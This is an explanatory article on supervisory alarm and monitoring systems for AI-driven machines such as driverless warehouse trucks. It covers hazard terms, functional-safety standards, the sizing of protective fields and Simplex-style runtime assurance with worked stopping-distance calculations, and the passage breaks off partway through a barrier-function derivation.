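# Continuous risk identification and alarm systems for AI-driven machines

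## What a supervisory alarm system does

A supervisory alarm system tracks a machine while it works and warns or acts when danger develops. It consists of sensors, a monitor that assesses from their readings whether danger is present or approaching, an alarm, and a response by a person or by the machine's own controls. The idea is old, and a pressure switch on a boiler fits the description. But robots and warehouse vehicles now make some of their decisions using models trained on data, and nobody can specify in advance what such a machine will do in every situation.

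### What makes a machine AI-driven

In a conventional machine, an engineer writes the rules. A rule such as "if something breaks the light beam, cut the motor" produces the same action every time, and anyone who reads the program can see why. An AI-driven machine chooses at least some of its actions with a learned model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm adjusts these values, using recorded examples or practice in simulation, until the outputs come close to what the trainers want. Any tendency to slow down for people is a pattern in how the function responds to camera images rather than a written rule, and the trainers learn how far it holds by testing.

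*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes the cycle in which such a machine works. Sensors measure the machine's body and surroundings, the model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and the motors move the machine. The movement changes the scene, which the sensors then measure again. Errors can arise at each step. An image may show an object's shape but leave its weight or friction uncertain. People and objects keep moving while the model computes, so the action it selects may no longer suit the scene when the machine carries it out. A skill learned under one set of conditions may also fail under another. For example, a robot may recognise a new cup but be unable to grip it. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in use and those in the training data.

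Some machines keep learning after delivery. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), notes that recent machines can learn new actions within their defined tasks. The law limits these actions rather than specifying them, and requires that the control system not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. A designer can specify the task, the boundaries and the outcomes that must not happen, but not the actions the machine will take within those limits, so something has to monitor the machine while it runs.

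### Hazard, harm, risk and the safe state

A driverless warehouse truck, for example, may carry pallets through aisles where workers on foot collect goods. A learned model picks the truck's path and speed from camera images. The European Union requires autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or other protective devices, or to carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. It requires both where the risk assessment calls for it. Fencing this truck off from workers would defeat its purpose, so it has to detect them.

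The vocabulary for describing the truck's dangers comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for the safe design of machinery. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, summarise it as a chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving mass of the truck and its load. It exists even when the truck drives through an empty building. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within the hazard's reach, as when a worker steps into the aisle ahead of the truck. A worker who is just as close but behind the rack in the next aisle may not be in a hazardous situation. Property and the environment can be exposed in the same way, as when a stack of glassware is in the truck's path. Harm is the injury or damage itself, such as a crushed foot.

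A supervisory system acts after a hazardous situation begins but before it causes harm, or shortly before the situation begins. It seldom removes the hazard itself, such as the movement of a truck, because the truck has to move to carry pallets.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes from safety engineering. If workers enter one aisle a hundred times a day and another once a week, a truck poses a greater risk in the busy aisle, although a collision would do the same damage in both. Slowing the truck reduces the severity. At half speed it has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so each collision does less harm even if workers cross its path as often as before. Some risk always remains, and Feakins and colleagues stress that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much they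 will tolerate.

A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the risk is acceptable. For the truck, this is usually standstill with the forks lowered. Stopping is not safe for every machine. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, as Gao and colleagues point out, and an arm holding a heavy load may have to put it down first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in such robots, concludes that no universally safe response exists. Designers have to work out the safe state for each machine, and often for each phase of its work. For example, a stationary truck is not yet in a safe state if it is holding a pallet four metres above a walkway.

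### The chain from observation to safe state

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory installation that includes every step of the supervisory chain. A robot works at a table, which workers occasionally approach to load or unload material. Sensors produce a 3D point cloud, which the software sorts into small cubes. A neural network then estimates danger by predicting how much of two zones an obstacle occupies. One zone covers the robot's working space, and the other extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The system compares these predictions with a threshold, which the developers set at 0.1% of a zone. The robot stops if occupancy of the inner zone exceeds the threshold, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone does. A light on the table shows red, yellow or green. During the factory trial, the system intervened repeatedly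 as workers approached. Its developers call it a research prototype and claim no certification for it.

In the truck, the estimate could be the distance to the nearest person, the time until contact at the present speed, or a calculated probability of collision. Each needs an alarm threshold. A cautious threshold produces more false alarms, while a tolerant one misses more real dangers. If the truck stops and nobody is harmed, the alarm may have been false or it may have prevented an accident. Gao and colleagues warn against treating a successful intervention as evidence of a false alarm.

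Once the response to an alarm has brought the machine to a safe state, most operators want it back at work. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this resumption stage in its design for a cell in which a person and a robot share a spot welder. When the person comes near the active welder, the safety controller detects the event, takes a mitigating action to reach a safe state, and later performs a separate resumption action so that the task does not stay paused. According to *Physical AI*, a return to normal operation should require evidence that the conditions behind the alarm have gone. For the truck, a worker's disappearance from the camera's view would alone be poor evidence, because she may be kneeling in front of the forks.

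Designers have to define the chain separately for each danger they monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what they should write down: the assumption or limit under watch, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the rest of the chain is fast enough.

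### Alarm and intervention

An alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from a person or a controller. An intervention is an automatic change in what the machine does, such as slowing, stopping or switching to another controller. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If nobody responds to a siren on a moving truck, the truck keeps moving. A filter that checks every command before it reaches the motors can reduce an excessive speed without alerting anyone. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two by authority, because an alarm prevents nothing unless a component or person has the authority to change or reject the machine's next action.

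Engineers use the word "supervisor" for both software and people, but European Union rules reserve it for the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. The supervisor must receive alerts to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisor's remote control is limited to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. (A safety function is one whose failure would directly increase the risk, such as stopping when a sensor detects a person.) The supervisor's alarm therefore adds to automatic protection and does not replace it. One practical reason is that human response is too slow for many contact, balance and collision events, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*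 assigns these to automatic protection on the machine.

### Watching the surroundings and watching the AI

Monitors also differ in what they observe. One kind tracks the physical situation: where the people are, how fast the truck is going, and how much room is left. It works without information about why the truck is heading for a worker. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the appeal of this arrangement, which is that engineers can place less trust in a complex system if they can trust a simple monitor to detect when that system is close to an unsafe condition.

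The monitor's weak point is its own perception of the scene. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) observes that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. If the truck's camera model mistakes a crouching worker for a carton, and the monitor relies on the same model for its distances to people, the monitor will miss the worker too.

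The other kind of monitor watches the AI. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines it in terms of a perception function f and an input x, such as a camera image. The monitor outputs 1 when it classifies f(x) as hazardous for the system, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the machine can then change its actions. A good monitor of this type scores well on three measures: how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains in spite of it, and how much useful work its alerts prevent. Repeated replanning, rising uncertainty or frequent corrections by a safety filter can also show that safety margins are shrinking before any single event counts as a failure.

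Each kind of monitor misses some risks that the other detects. If glare from a wet floor confuses the camera model while the aisle is empty, a monitor of the AI should raise an alarm, but a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles would detect nothing. A worker might also stumble into the truck's path while the camera model is working perfectly. The scanner should then react, but the monitor of the AI would have no fault to detect.

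### How early the alarm must come

A correct alarm can still be useless. The lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment at which harm would occur if the machine carried on. For the system to protect anyone,

lead time > response time + time to reach the safe state.

As an illustration, suppose the truck travels at 2 m/s, somewhat faster than a brisk walk. Its technical response time, from the alarm until the brakes take hold, is 0.3 s, and it then brakes at 1.5 m/s². Braking to a standstill takes 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 s, so the alarm has to come more than 0.3 + 1.33 = 1.63 s before the harm. In that time the truck travels 0.6 m before the brakes take hold and 1.33 m while braking, 1.93 m in all.

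For a collision, the condition is cautious because braking also delays the truck's arrival. If a worker is standing still 2.4 m ahead, contact is only 1.2 s away at full speed, but a braking truck stops about half a metre short of her. The margin is smaller if she is walking towards the truck, because she keeps moving while it brakes. Other harms have no such margin. If a pallet is sliding off the raised forks, braking does not delay its fall, so the forks must be down before it falls.

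Lead time is measured from the alarm, so any delay before the alarm shortens the warning. If the monitor works from an image that is 0.2 s old, the truck is already 0.4 m closer to the worker than the image shows. Slowing the truck early helps more than most improvements to the electronics could. At 1 m/s the same truck needs 0.97 s and 0.63 m to stop, which is a good argument for a graded response like the one in the factory cell, with a slow-down zone outside the stop zone.

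### Five views and three questions

Engineers disagree about what should monitor the machine. Conventional functional safety relies on fixed safety functions. Designers identify the hazards, assign each a protective reaction, and show that the reaction fails rarely enough to meet the required safety integrity level. Advocates of runtime assurance accept an unverified AI controller and add a verified monitor and a fallback controller. Dynamic risk assessment calculates the current risk as the machine operates, so the truck could drive fast in an empty aisle and slowly in a crowded one. Machine-learning researchers train monitors on data, hoping to catch failures that no engineer has written a rule for. Others rely on a human supervisor, who receives the alarm and decides what to do.

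These views differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can list the hazards before the machine goes into use. Obi and colleagues argue that checks against prewritten constraints catch only what the engineer thought of, an objection that applies most strongly to fixed functions and verified monitors. The second is whether the alarms come early enough, and are right often enough that the truck still gets its work done and people still heed them. The third is whether anyone can show that the monitor is reliable and independent of the AI it watches. If both depend on one camera, dirt on the lens can disable them together.

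## Conventional functional safety

Machine builders run each safety function on equipment that they keep as separate as they can from the ordinary controls, a practice that long predates trucks that steer by camera. On the warehouse truck, a laser scanner near the floor cuts the drive and applies the brakes if anything enters a zone ahead. The scanner takes no input from the learned model, so it can still detect a worker when a dirty camera lens has sent the truck towards her.

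Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective functions working correctly. The general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic protection in every industry. Machine builders mostly use two standards adapted to machinery, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. All three rely on engineers being able to identify the dangers in advance.

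### From a hazard to a safety function

The procedure begins with a risk assessment under ISO 12100. The designer first sets the limits of the machine. For the truck, these might be a dry indoor floor, pallets up to a certain weight, adult workers on foot, and foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on the forks. The designer then lists the hazards within these limits, estimates the risk of each, and decides whether that risk is acceptable.

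If a risk is not acceptable, ISO 12100 sets the order of the remedies. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for example by lowering the top speed. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings and instructions deal only with the risk that remains. The designer then repeats the assessment, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a hard emergency stop may protect a worker in front of a truck but throw the pallet onto another worker beside it.

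Safety functions are classed as protective devices. The designer must define exactly what triggers each one, what the machine then does, and how quickly. For example, a specification can include "When an object enters the protective field, remove drive power and apply the brakes within 0.3 s", but "Stop for people" is too vague to build or test.

The next step is to decide how reliable the function must be. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 express this as a safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849 as a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 13849 includes a decision tree for choosing the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people come within reach of the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm. The truck can injure someone seriously, and workers cross its path all day, so the function needs PL d if they can usually step aside and PL e if they cannot,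 as in an aisle with no room beside the truck.

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), numbered ISO 3691-4, lists significant hazards of driverless trucks and sets requirements for them. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide to the standard's 2020 edition from a German maker of safety controls, gives the minimum performance levels (PLs). Person detection, brake control and the emergency stop need PL d. Overspeed detection needs PL c, and load handling needs PL b, although designers may often have to raise the load-handling level once they consider the load's weight and height.

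Engineers then choose components, calculate whether the design reaches the required level, and validate it. Validation combines analysis with tests, some of which introduce deliberate faults. A tester might disconnect one of two signal wires to check that the truck stops, or drive the fully loaded truck at a dummy. The IEC 61508 life cycle continues until the machine goes out of service. Anyone who changes the machine has to work out which earlier results the change affects and repeat the work from there.

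### How rarely a safety function may fail

The truck's scanner has to work many times a day. For functions used this often or continuously, IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels by the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, every | Corresponding PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | b and c |
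| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | none |

The intervals assume that the machine runs day and night. PL d covers the same band as SIL 2. *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by SICK, which makes safety laser scanners, gives SIL 2 as the limit for a function that relies on such a scanner.

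A failure that occurs every few hundred years on one truck occurs much more often across a warehouse fleet. A hundred trucks working 6,000 hours a year each accumulate 600,000 hours. At the highest failure rate in the PL d band, one of them would lose its person detection about every 20 months, and at the lowest, about every 17 years. The fault would injure someone only if a worker also stepped in front of that truck before anyone noticed it.

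These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a transistor burning out. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate how often such failures happen from experience with many similar parts. Designers reduce the danger with redundancy, giving the function two channels, either of which can stop the truck.

A simplified calculation shows how much redundancy can achieve. Suppose one channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 11 years, which is just too often even for SIL 1. Add a second, identical channel and a test every 24 hours that reveals any failure. If the channels fail independently, the function is lost only when both fail between two tests, and the rate for that is

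(10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

But some causes, such as overheating, a voltage surge or a faulty batch of parts, disable both channels at once. If only 2% of failures are common-cause failures, they contribute 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about eighty times as much as the independent failures. This puts the function at SIL 2. A third identical channel would barely help, because the same causes would disable it too.

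The calculation also depends on diagnostic coverage, the proportion of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that automatic tests detect. Under ISO 13849, coverage is low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high at 99% or more. At 90% coverage, a single channel with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour still has undetected dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The detected failures become harmless only if the truck reaches a safe state before anyone needs the missing protection.

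Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. If a technician enters a protective field that is half a metre too short, every truck with that setting will stop too late every time. Comparing two redundant channels will not reveal the mistake if both use the same wrong setting. Failure rates for parts don't cover such mistakes, so the standards require methods that make them less likely and easier to find: written specifications, independent reviews, systematic tests, control over changes, and competent staff. A learned model's errors are also largely systematic, and a second copy of the truck's camera model would make the same error on the same image.

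### Sizing the protective field

The scanner's protective field is the area in which any detected object makes the truck stop. At 2 m/s, the truck takes 1.63 s to stop and travels 1.93 m in that time. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 × 1.63 = 2.61 m, so the field has to be about 4.5 m long for the truck to stop before reaching her.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard numbered ISO 13855, deals with this kind of calculation. Its 2024 edition added a method for mobile machines and for people who may approach from any direction. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as

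S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z.

S is the separation distance, K the speed at which the person approaches, and T the whole time from detection until the machine is safe. The standard value of K for walking is 1.6 m/s. Engineers who determine T by measurement take the longest of ten results. S_M is the distance the hazard itself moves:

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_s².

Here v₀ is the truck's initial speed, d is its deceleration and t_m is, in this example, the 1.33 s it spends braking. The last term accounts for any acceleration, at a rate a, during the control system's response time t_s. It is zero for a truck at steady speed, which leaves 2 × 1.63 − 0.75 × 1.33² = 1.93 m, the same stopping distance as before. The 4.5 m is therefore K × T + S_M, with two allowances still to be added.

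D_DS allows for the distance a body part can move past the edge of the field before the scanner responds. Z covers uncertainties. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, lists among them measurement errors, brakes that lose torque, and low ground clearance on vehicles. These allowances can be large. In DGUV's example, a fixed robot stops in 0.3 s, during which a walking person covers 0.48 m. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 mm thick, the required distance is 0.97 m. If objects must be 70 mm thick for reliable detection, the distance rises to 1.45 m, because the sensor might miss an arm and the designer has to allow for the arm's full reach. DGUV also gives an allowance of 1.2 m, depending on the field's height, for a person who leans over a horizontal field with an outstretched arm. If all of that applied to the truck, its field would have to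 reach about 5.7 m.

Few driverless trucks at this speed need so long a field in practice, because trucks built to ISO 3691-4 follow its requirements for detecting people in their path where these differ from a general standard such as ISO 13855. SICK calculates the length of a vehicle's field from the stopping distance plus supplements, and discusses braking and response times but not walking speed. For the example truck, this might give a field of about 2.3 m.

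The shorter field works if the worker is standing still, or stops when she notices the truck. If she keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they collide two thirds of a second after the scanner detects her, with the truck still moving at about 1.45 m/s. With a 4.5 m field, her safety does not depend on her noticing the truck, at least as long as she walks. ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling.

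Changes to the machine can change the required separation distance. If heavier pallets reduce the truck's braking from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s², it needs 2.27 m and 1.97 s to stop, and the required distance to a walking worker grows from 4.5 to 5.4 m. If a warehouse manager raises the permitted load without repeating the calculation, the distance will be 0.9 m too short, even though every component still works as designed.

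By default, a safety scanner has to detect an object in two successive rotations before it stops the truck. Engineers can require more rotations so that dust or welding sparks do not trigger a stop, but SICK warns that every extra scan adds to the response time. If the scanner rotates once every 40 ms, the truck moves another 8 cm and a person walks another 6 cm during each extra scan, so the protective field has to be longer.

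### Monitoring in conventional machines

Much of conventional safety runs continuously while the machine operates, although it is often described as something engineers finish before the machine starts. Early driverless vehicles had pressure-sensitive bumpers that could trigger a stop only after touching an obstacle, according to the trade magazine Control Design. The vehicles had to drive slowly enough for that contact to be harmless. Laser scanners replaced contact with measurement at a distance. They send out pulses of light, time the reflections, and build a profile of the surroundings with each rotation.

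The protective field can also change with the truck's speed. Wheel sensors measure the speed, and the scanner switches to a longer field when the truck drives fast and a shorter one when it slows. A warning field beyond the protective field can slow the truck first, so that it seldom has to stop. Because the scanner selects the protective field by speed, the speed measurement is part of the protection. If a wheel sensor reported 1 m/s at a true speed of 2 m/s, the scanner would select a field far too short, even if the scanner itself was working correctly.

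Other monitors check the safety equipment. A watchdog is a timer that the control software must reset at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and cuts the power. Safety controllers send brief test pulses through their outputs to find short circuits, and compare the signals of two channels that should agree.

These monitors differ from the newer proposals in what they measure and when engineers fix the rule. The scanner measures whether an object is inside a boundary. It does not estimate whether the object is a person, the direction that person is walking or the camera model's confidence. Engineers define and test every field and switching condition before delivery. At runtime the truck selects from that set and never calculates an acceptable risk for a situation the engineers left out.

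This arrangement leaves the AI considerable freedom. Pilz describes a vehicle that meets a person in an aisle. If she is standing in the middle and the vehicle cannot pass with 500 mm of clearance, it has to stop. If she is near one side, the obstacle-avoidance software may find a way around her. That software is not safety-rated and does not need to be, because the scanner's fields and the speed limits apply to whatever path it finds. If the new path leaves only 100 to 500 mm between the vehicle and the wall, the site operator has to classify that strip as a hazard zone, put up warnings, and limit the vehicle to 1.2 m/s. A learned planner could replace the software without changing the division of work.

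### Standards under revision

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. In May 2025, the draft of Part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), completed its enquiry stage, in which national committees consider the draft. Voting on the final text is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps with the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

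The new edition keeps the basic method. According to IEC (2026), Part 1 clarifies how AI, human factors and security fit into the scope, but confines the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance. The edition has no procedure for assigning a SIL to a neural network. Part 1 also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the quality of design that protects it against systematic failure, and sets levels of independence for the people who carry out assurance work. IEC says that Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostics and common-cause failures. The main changes it lists for Part 3, which covers software, include new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to make sure that it has broken nothing.

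The machinery standards have changed faster. IEC (2021) extended IEC 62061 beyond electrical technology, and the standard's second amendment, *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2026), appeared on 20 March 2026. ISO 13849-1 has been in its fourth edition since 2023.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in early 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers and Part 2 to the companies that build robots into working installations. The new edition incorporates rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which ISO had previously published as a separate technical specification. It also makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity, since an intruder who can change a speed limit can disable the protection that depends on it. A robot may now work close to people in more ways than the 2011 edition described in detail,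 but engineers must still set its speed, distance or contact force limits in advance and validate them.

### The case for fixed rules

The best argument for conventional functional safety is that it does not require anyone to predict what the AI will do. A planner may choose among millions of paths, too many to test, but the truck can cause harm in much fewer ways: it can strike someone, crush a foot, drop its load or tip over. A rule that stops the truck whenever its scanner detects an object within a certain distance works equally well whether the truck got there because of a sensible plan, a software error or a misread camera image. When the supplier updates the model, engineers have to check whether the new behaviour creates hazards or overloads the brakes, but they do not have to prove the scanner's reliability again.

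Fixed rules are also predictable for the people nearby. After a week in the warehouse, workers have learned roughly where the truck stops. If a monitor stopped the truck at 4 m one day and 2 m the next, based on a probability estimate the workers couldn't see, both decisions might be right but still leave them unsure what to expect.

Buyers and regulators can check failure rates. A claim of PL d rests on component data, a known circuit structure, measured diagnostic coverage and an assessment of common-cause failures, so another engineer can repeat the calculation. The resulting rate covers only failures of the function as specified and can't show whether 4.5 m was the right distance. Developers of learned components seldom have even a failure rate of this limited kind.

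Responsibility is also clear. The manufacturer is responsible for the truck and its safety functions, and the site operator for the workplace, including floors, zones and training. After an accident, investigators can check whether the field was too short, the scanner failed or somebody raised the load limit, and in each case identify the person or company that had the duty to prevent it.

### The price of planning for the worst case

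Critics object that a rule designed for the worst case applies in every other case too. More than half of the truck's 4.5 m field allows for a person walking straight towards it throughout the stop. For a worker standing at a shelf 3 m ahead, the 1.93 m stopping distance plus a margin would be enough, but the truck still stops. SICK, which sells the scanners, advises keeping fields as small as safety permits, because large ones cause more stoppages and force vehicles to keep further apart.

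Protective stops that waste time can also reduce safety. In studies for DGUV, cautious operators kept an extra distance from the edge of the detection zone, while others optimised their routes and accepted entering it if that did not reduce productivity much. DGUV warns that frequent unwanted stops give people an incentive to tamper with the protection. People may therefore switch off a field that is safe in theory if it stops the truck too often.

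Defenders of fixed rules reply that much of this lost performance comes from poor design. At 1.2 m/s, the example truck would need a field of only 2.6 m instead of 4.5 m. Engineers can shape fields to fit the aisle, use warning fields to slow the truck early, and mark the floor. They can also choose for each zone whether the truck drives slowly or drives fast with frequent stops. These measures recover much of the performance but not all of it, because a fixed field triggers the same response whether a worker is walking away from the truck or towards it.

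The other objection concerns hazards that nobody listed. Each standard has limits that are easy to reach. ISO 3691-4 leaves out the additional hazards of freezers, public areas and loads such as molten metal. ISO 13855 does not cover objects that the machine throws out or parts that fall under gravity, so a field of the right length gives no protection from a pallet sliding off the forks. Even within these limits, an AI-driven truck may combine actions in a way that no engineer considered. For example, it might learn to save time by turning with its forks raised, and become unstable at a speed that is safe with the forks down.

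Defenders of conventional functional safety can reasonably reply that when a standard explicitly excludes freezers, designers know that using a truck in one requires a separate assessment. A hazard found in one warehouse can also lead to a new safety function for every truck of that type. Designers can forbid fast turns with raised forks without knowing why the model would attempt one. But someone has to think of forbidding them, and a risk assessment doesn't measure what the assessors overlooked. The conventional method is strongest where a few physical limits can prevent every serious harm. That may be nearly true for a truck on a flat floor, but a walking robot that handles unfamiliar objects could hurt someone in far more ways, possibly including by standing still.

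## A verified monitor around an unverified AI controller

Like the protective field, runtime assurance sets a limit that applies whatever the AI does. But the monitor calculates this limit while the machine works, from the machine's present state and the AI's next command. The AI controls the machine until one of its commands could make harm unavoidable. A switch then hands control to a simpler fallback controller, which brings the machine to a safe state. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the fallback, but not the learned model.

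### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper. He called it the Simplex architecture and summed it up in the title of a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic version. A high-performance controller, which may contain faults, runs the machine in normal operation. Engineers certify a fallback controller in advance, along with a decision module that acts as both monitor and switch. The module checks the machine at regular intervals and switches to the fallback if the machine could leave its safe region before the next check.

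On the warehouse truck, the learned model is the high-performance controller, and the fallback might simply cut the drive and brake in a straight line. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, points out that verification gets no harder as the AI grows more complex. As with the scanner, engineers need not repeat it when the supplier retrains the model. But the tutorial doesn't treat runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the AI itself. If the truck drove at every worker it met, each worker's safety would depend on the brakes.

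ASTM International, a standards organisation, adopted the design in F3269, its first standard on runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. The standard's architecture allows several fallbacks, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The switch then needs a rule for when they conflict. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a boundary while climbing away from the ground. The truck has a similar conflict if braking hard for a worker would throw the pallet off its forks. The second edition of F3269 also allows for filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

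Current proposals apply the same structure to much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for robots and vehicles that use foundation models, large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. A Simplex layer, with a monitor and a verified safe controller, would watch over the learned controller during operation.

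### The last moment to switch

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish two sets of states, where a state x is the list of numbers that describe the machine, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the harm is not happening:

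C_A = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}.

For the car, φ(x) is the distance to the wall. The safe set C_S is a part of C_A that the machine, under a given controller, never leaves:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

The car is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. If a monitor waits until the machine leaves the constraint set, it switches to the fallback at the moment of the crash, so it has to switch while the machine is still in the safe set. The size of the safe set depends on what the fallback can do, so better brakes enlarge it and a heavier load shrinks it.

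For the truck and a standing obstacle at distance d, the safe set contains the states in which

d ≥ 0.3v + v²/(2 × 1.5).

The right-hand side is the truck's stopping distance at speed v. At d = 3 m, the condition becomes v² + 0.9v − 9 ≤ 0, which gives a maximum speed of about 2.6 m/s. The limit falls to 2.0 m/s at 2 m and 1.3 m/s at 1 m, so the AI can still drive right up to a shelf if it goes slowly enough.

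Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second. The truck is travelling at 2.5 m/s, 3.2 m from a standing worker, and needs 2.83 m to stop. The AI commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The monitor calculates that by the next check the truck would be 2.95 m from the worker, travelling at 2.6 m/s, and would need 3.03 m to stop. It rejects the command, and the fallback controller brakes with 37 cm to spare. If the AI had commanded a constant speed instead, the truck would still need 2.83 m to stop at the next check, less than the 2.95 m available, and the monitor would pass the command unchanged.

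The switch also has to cut the drive immediately. If the truck kept accelerating during the 0.3 s before the brakes take hold, it would need 3.4 m to stop and would hit her. The formula also treats her as stationary. If she may walk towards the truck, the monitor has to add the same allowance that is used for a protective field, 1.6 × (0.3 + v/1.5), which lowers the permitted speed at 3 m from 2.6 to 1.4 m/s.

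Designers have to decide when the AI gets control back after an intervention. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the check passes again, so the truck may alternate between hard braking and acceleration. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a full stop or a person's approval.

The same reasoning works for harms other than collisions. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that must never run out of power and has no map of the charging stations. Its monitor orders a return to the last station when the battery charge B falls to

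B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε) × E_out.

E_out is the energy the rover has used since that station, and ε allows for a return trip that uses more energy than the trip out. The other terms cover one more step forward, the turn, and the way back over that step. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of 100 units left and arrived with 0.07. The margin could be this small because the simulated rover made no errors in steering or in measuring its position, so ε was zero.

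### Reachable sets

Engineers can work out the truck's safe set on paper. For a machine with many joints or a complicated motion they often cannot, so the monitor simulates the fallback during operation. Let b(t; x) be the state t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The monitor accepts x if

b(t; x) is in C_A for all t from 0 to T, and b(T; x) is in C_B.

C_B is a small set of states in which the machine can safely remain, such as standstill with the forks lowered. Because the simulation ends in C_B, simulating a few seconds can establish that the machine will stay safe indefinitely. A longer simulation lets the AI use more of the available space, but prediction errors grow with its length.

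A single simulation assumes that the monitor knows the machine's state exactly. Reachability analysis calculates every state that the machine could be in:

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) is in X₀ and the disturbances stay within W}.

X₀ contains all starting states that fit the sensor readings, and W contains the disturbances that the engineers allow for. The fallback is safe if no R(t) up to time T includes a harmful state and R(T) lies entirely within C_B.

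Suppose that in the example the truck's speed is uncertain by 0.1 m/s and the worker's distance by 5 cm, and that the truck's braking varies between 1.2 and 1.5 m/s², depending on the load. The truck could then stop anywhere from 2.64 to 3.60 m ahead, while the worker could be only 3.15 m away. Reachability analysis therefore rejects this state, which the simple formula accepted with 37 cm to spare, and would have made the truck slow down earlier.

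### Barrier functions

Full braking wears out the machine and may shift the load, when a small correction would often be enough. A control barrier function makes such corrections possible. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the truck,

h = d − 0.3v − v²/3.

The usual rule is dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. Since d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration a, the rule becomes

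a ≤ (γh − v) / (0.3 + 2v/3).

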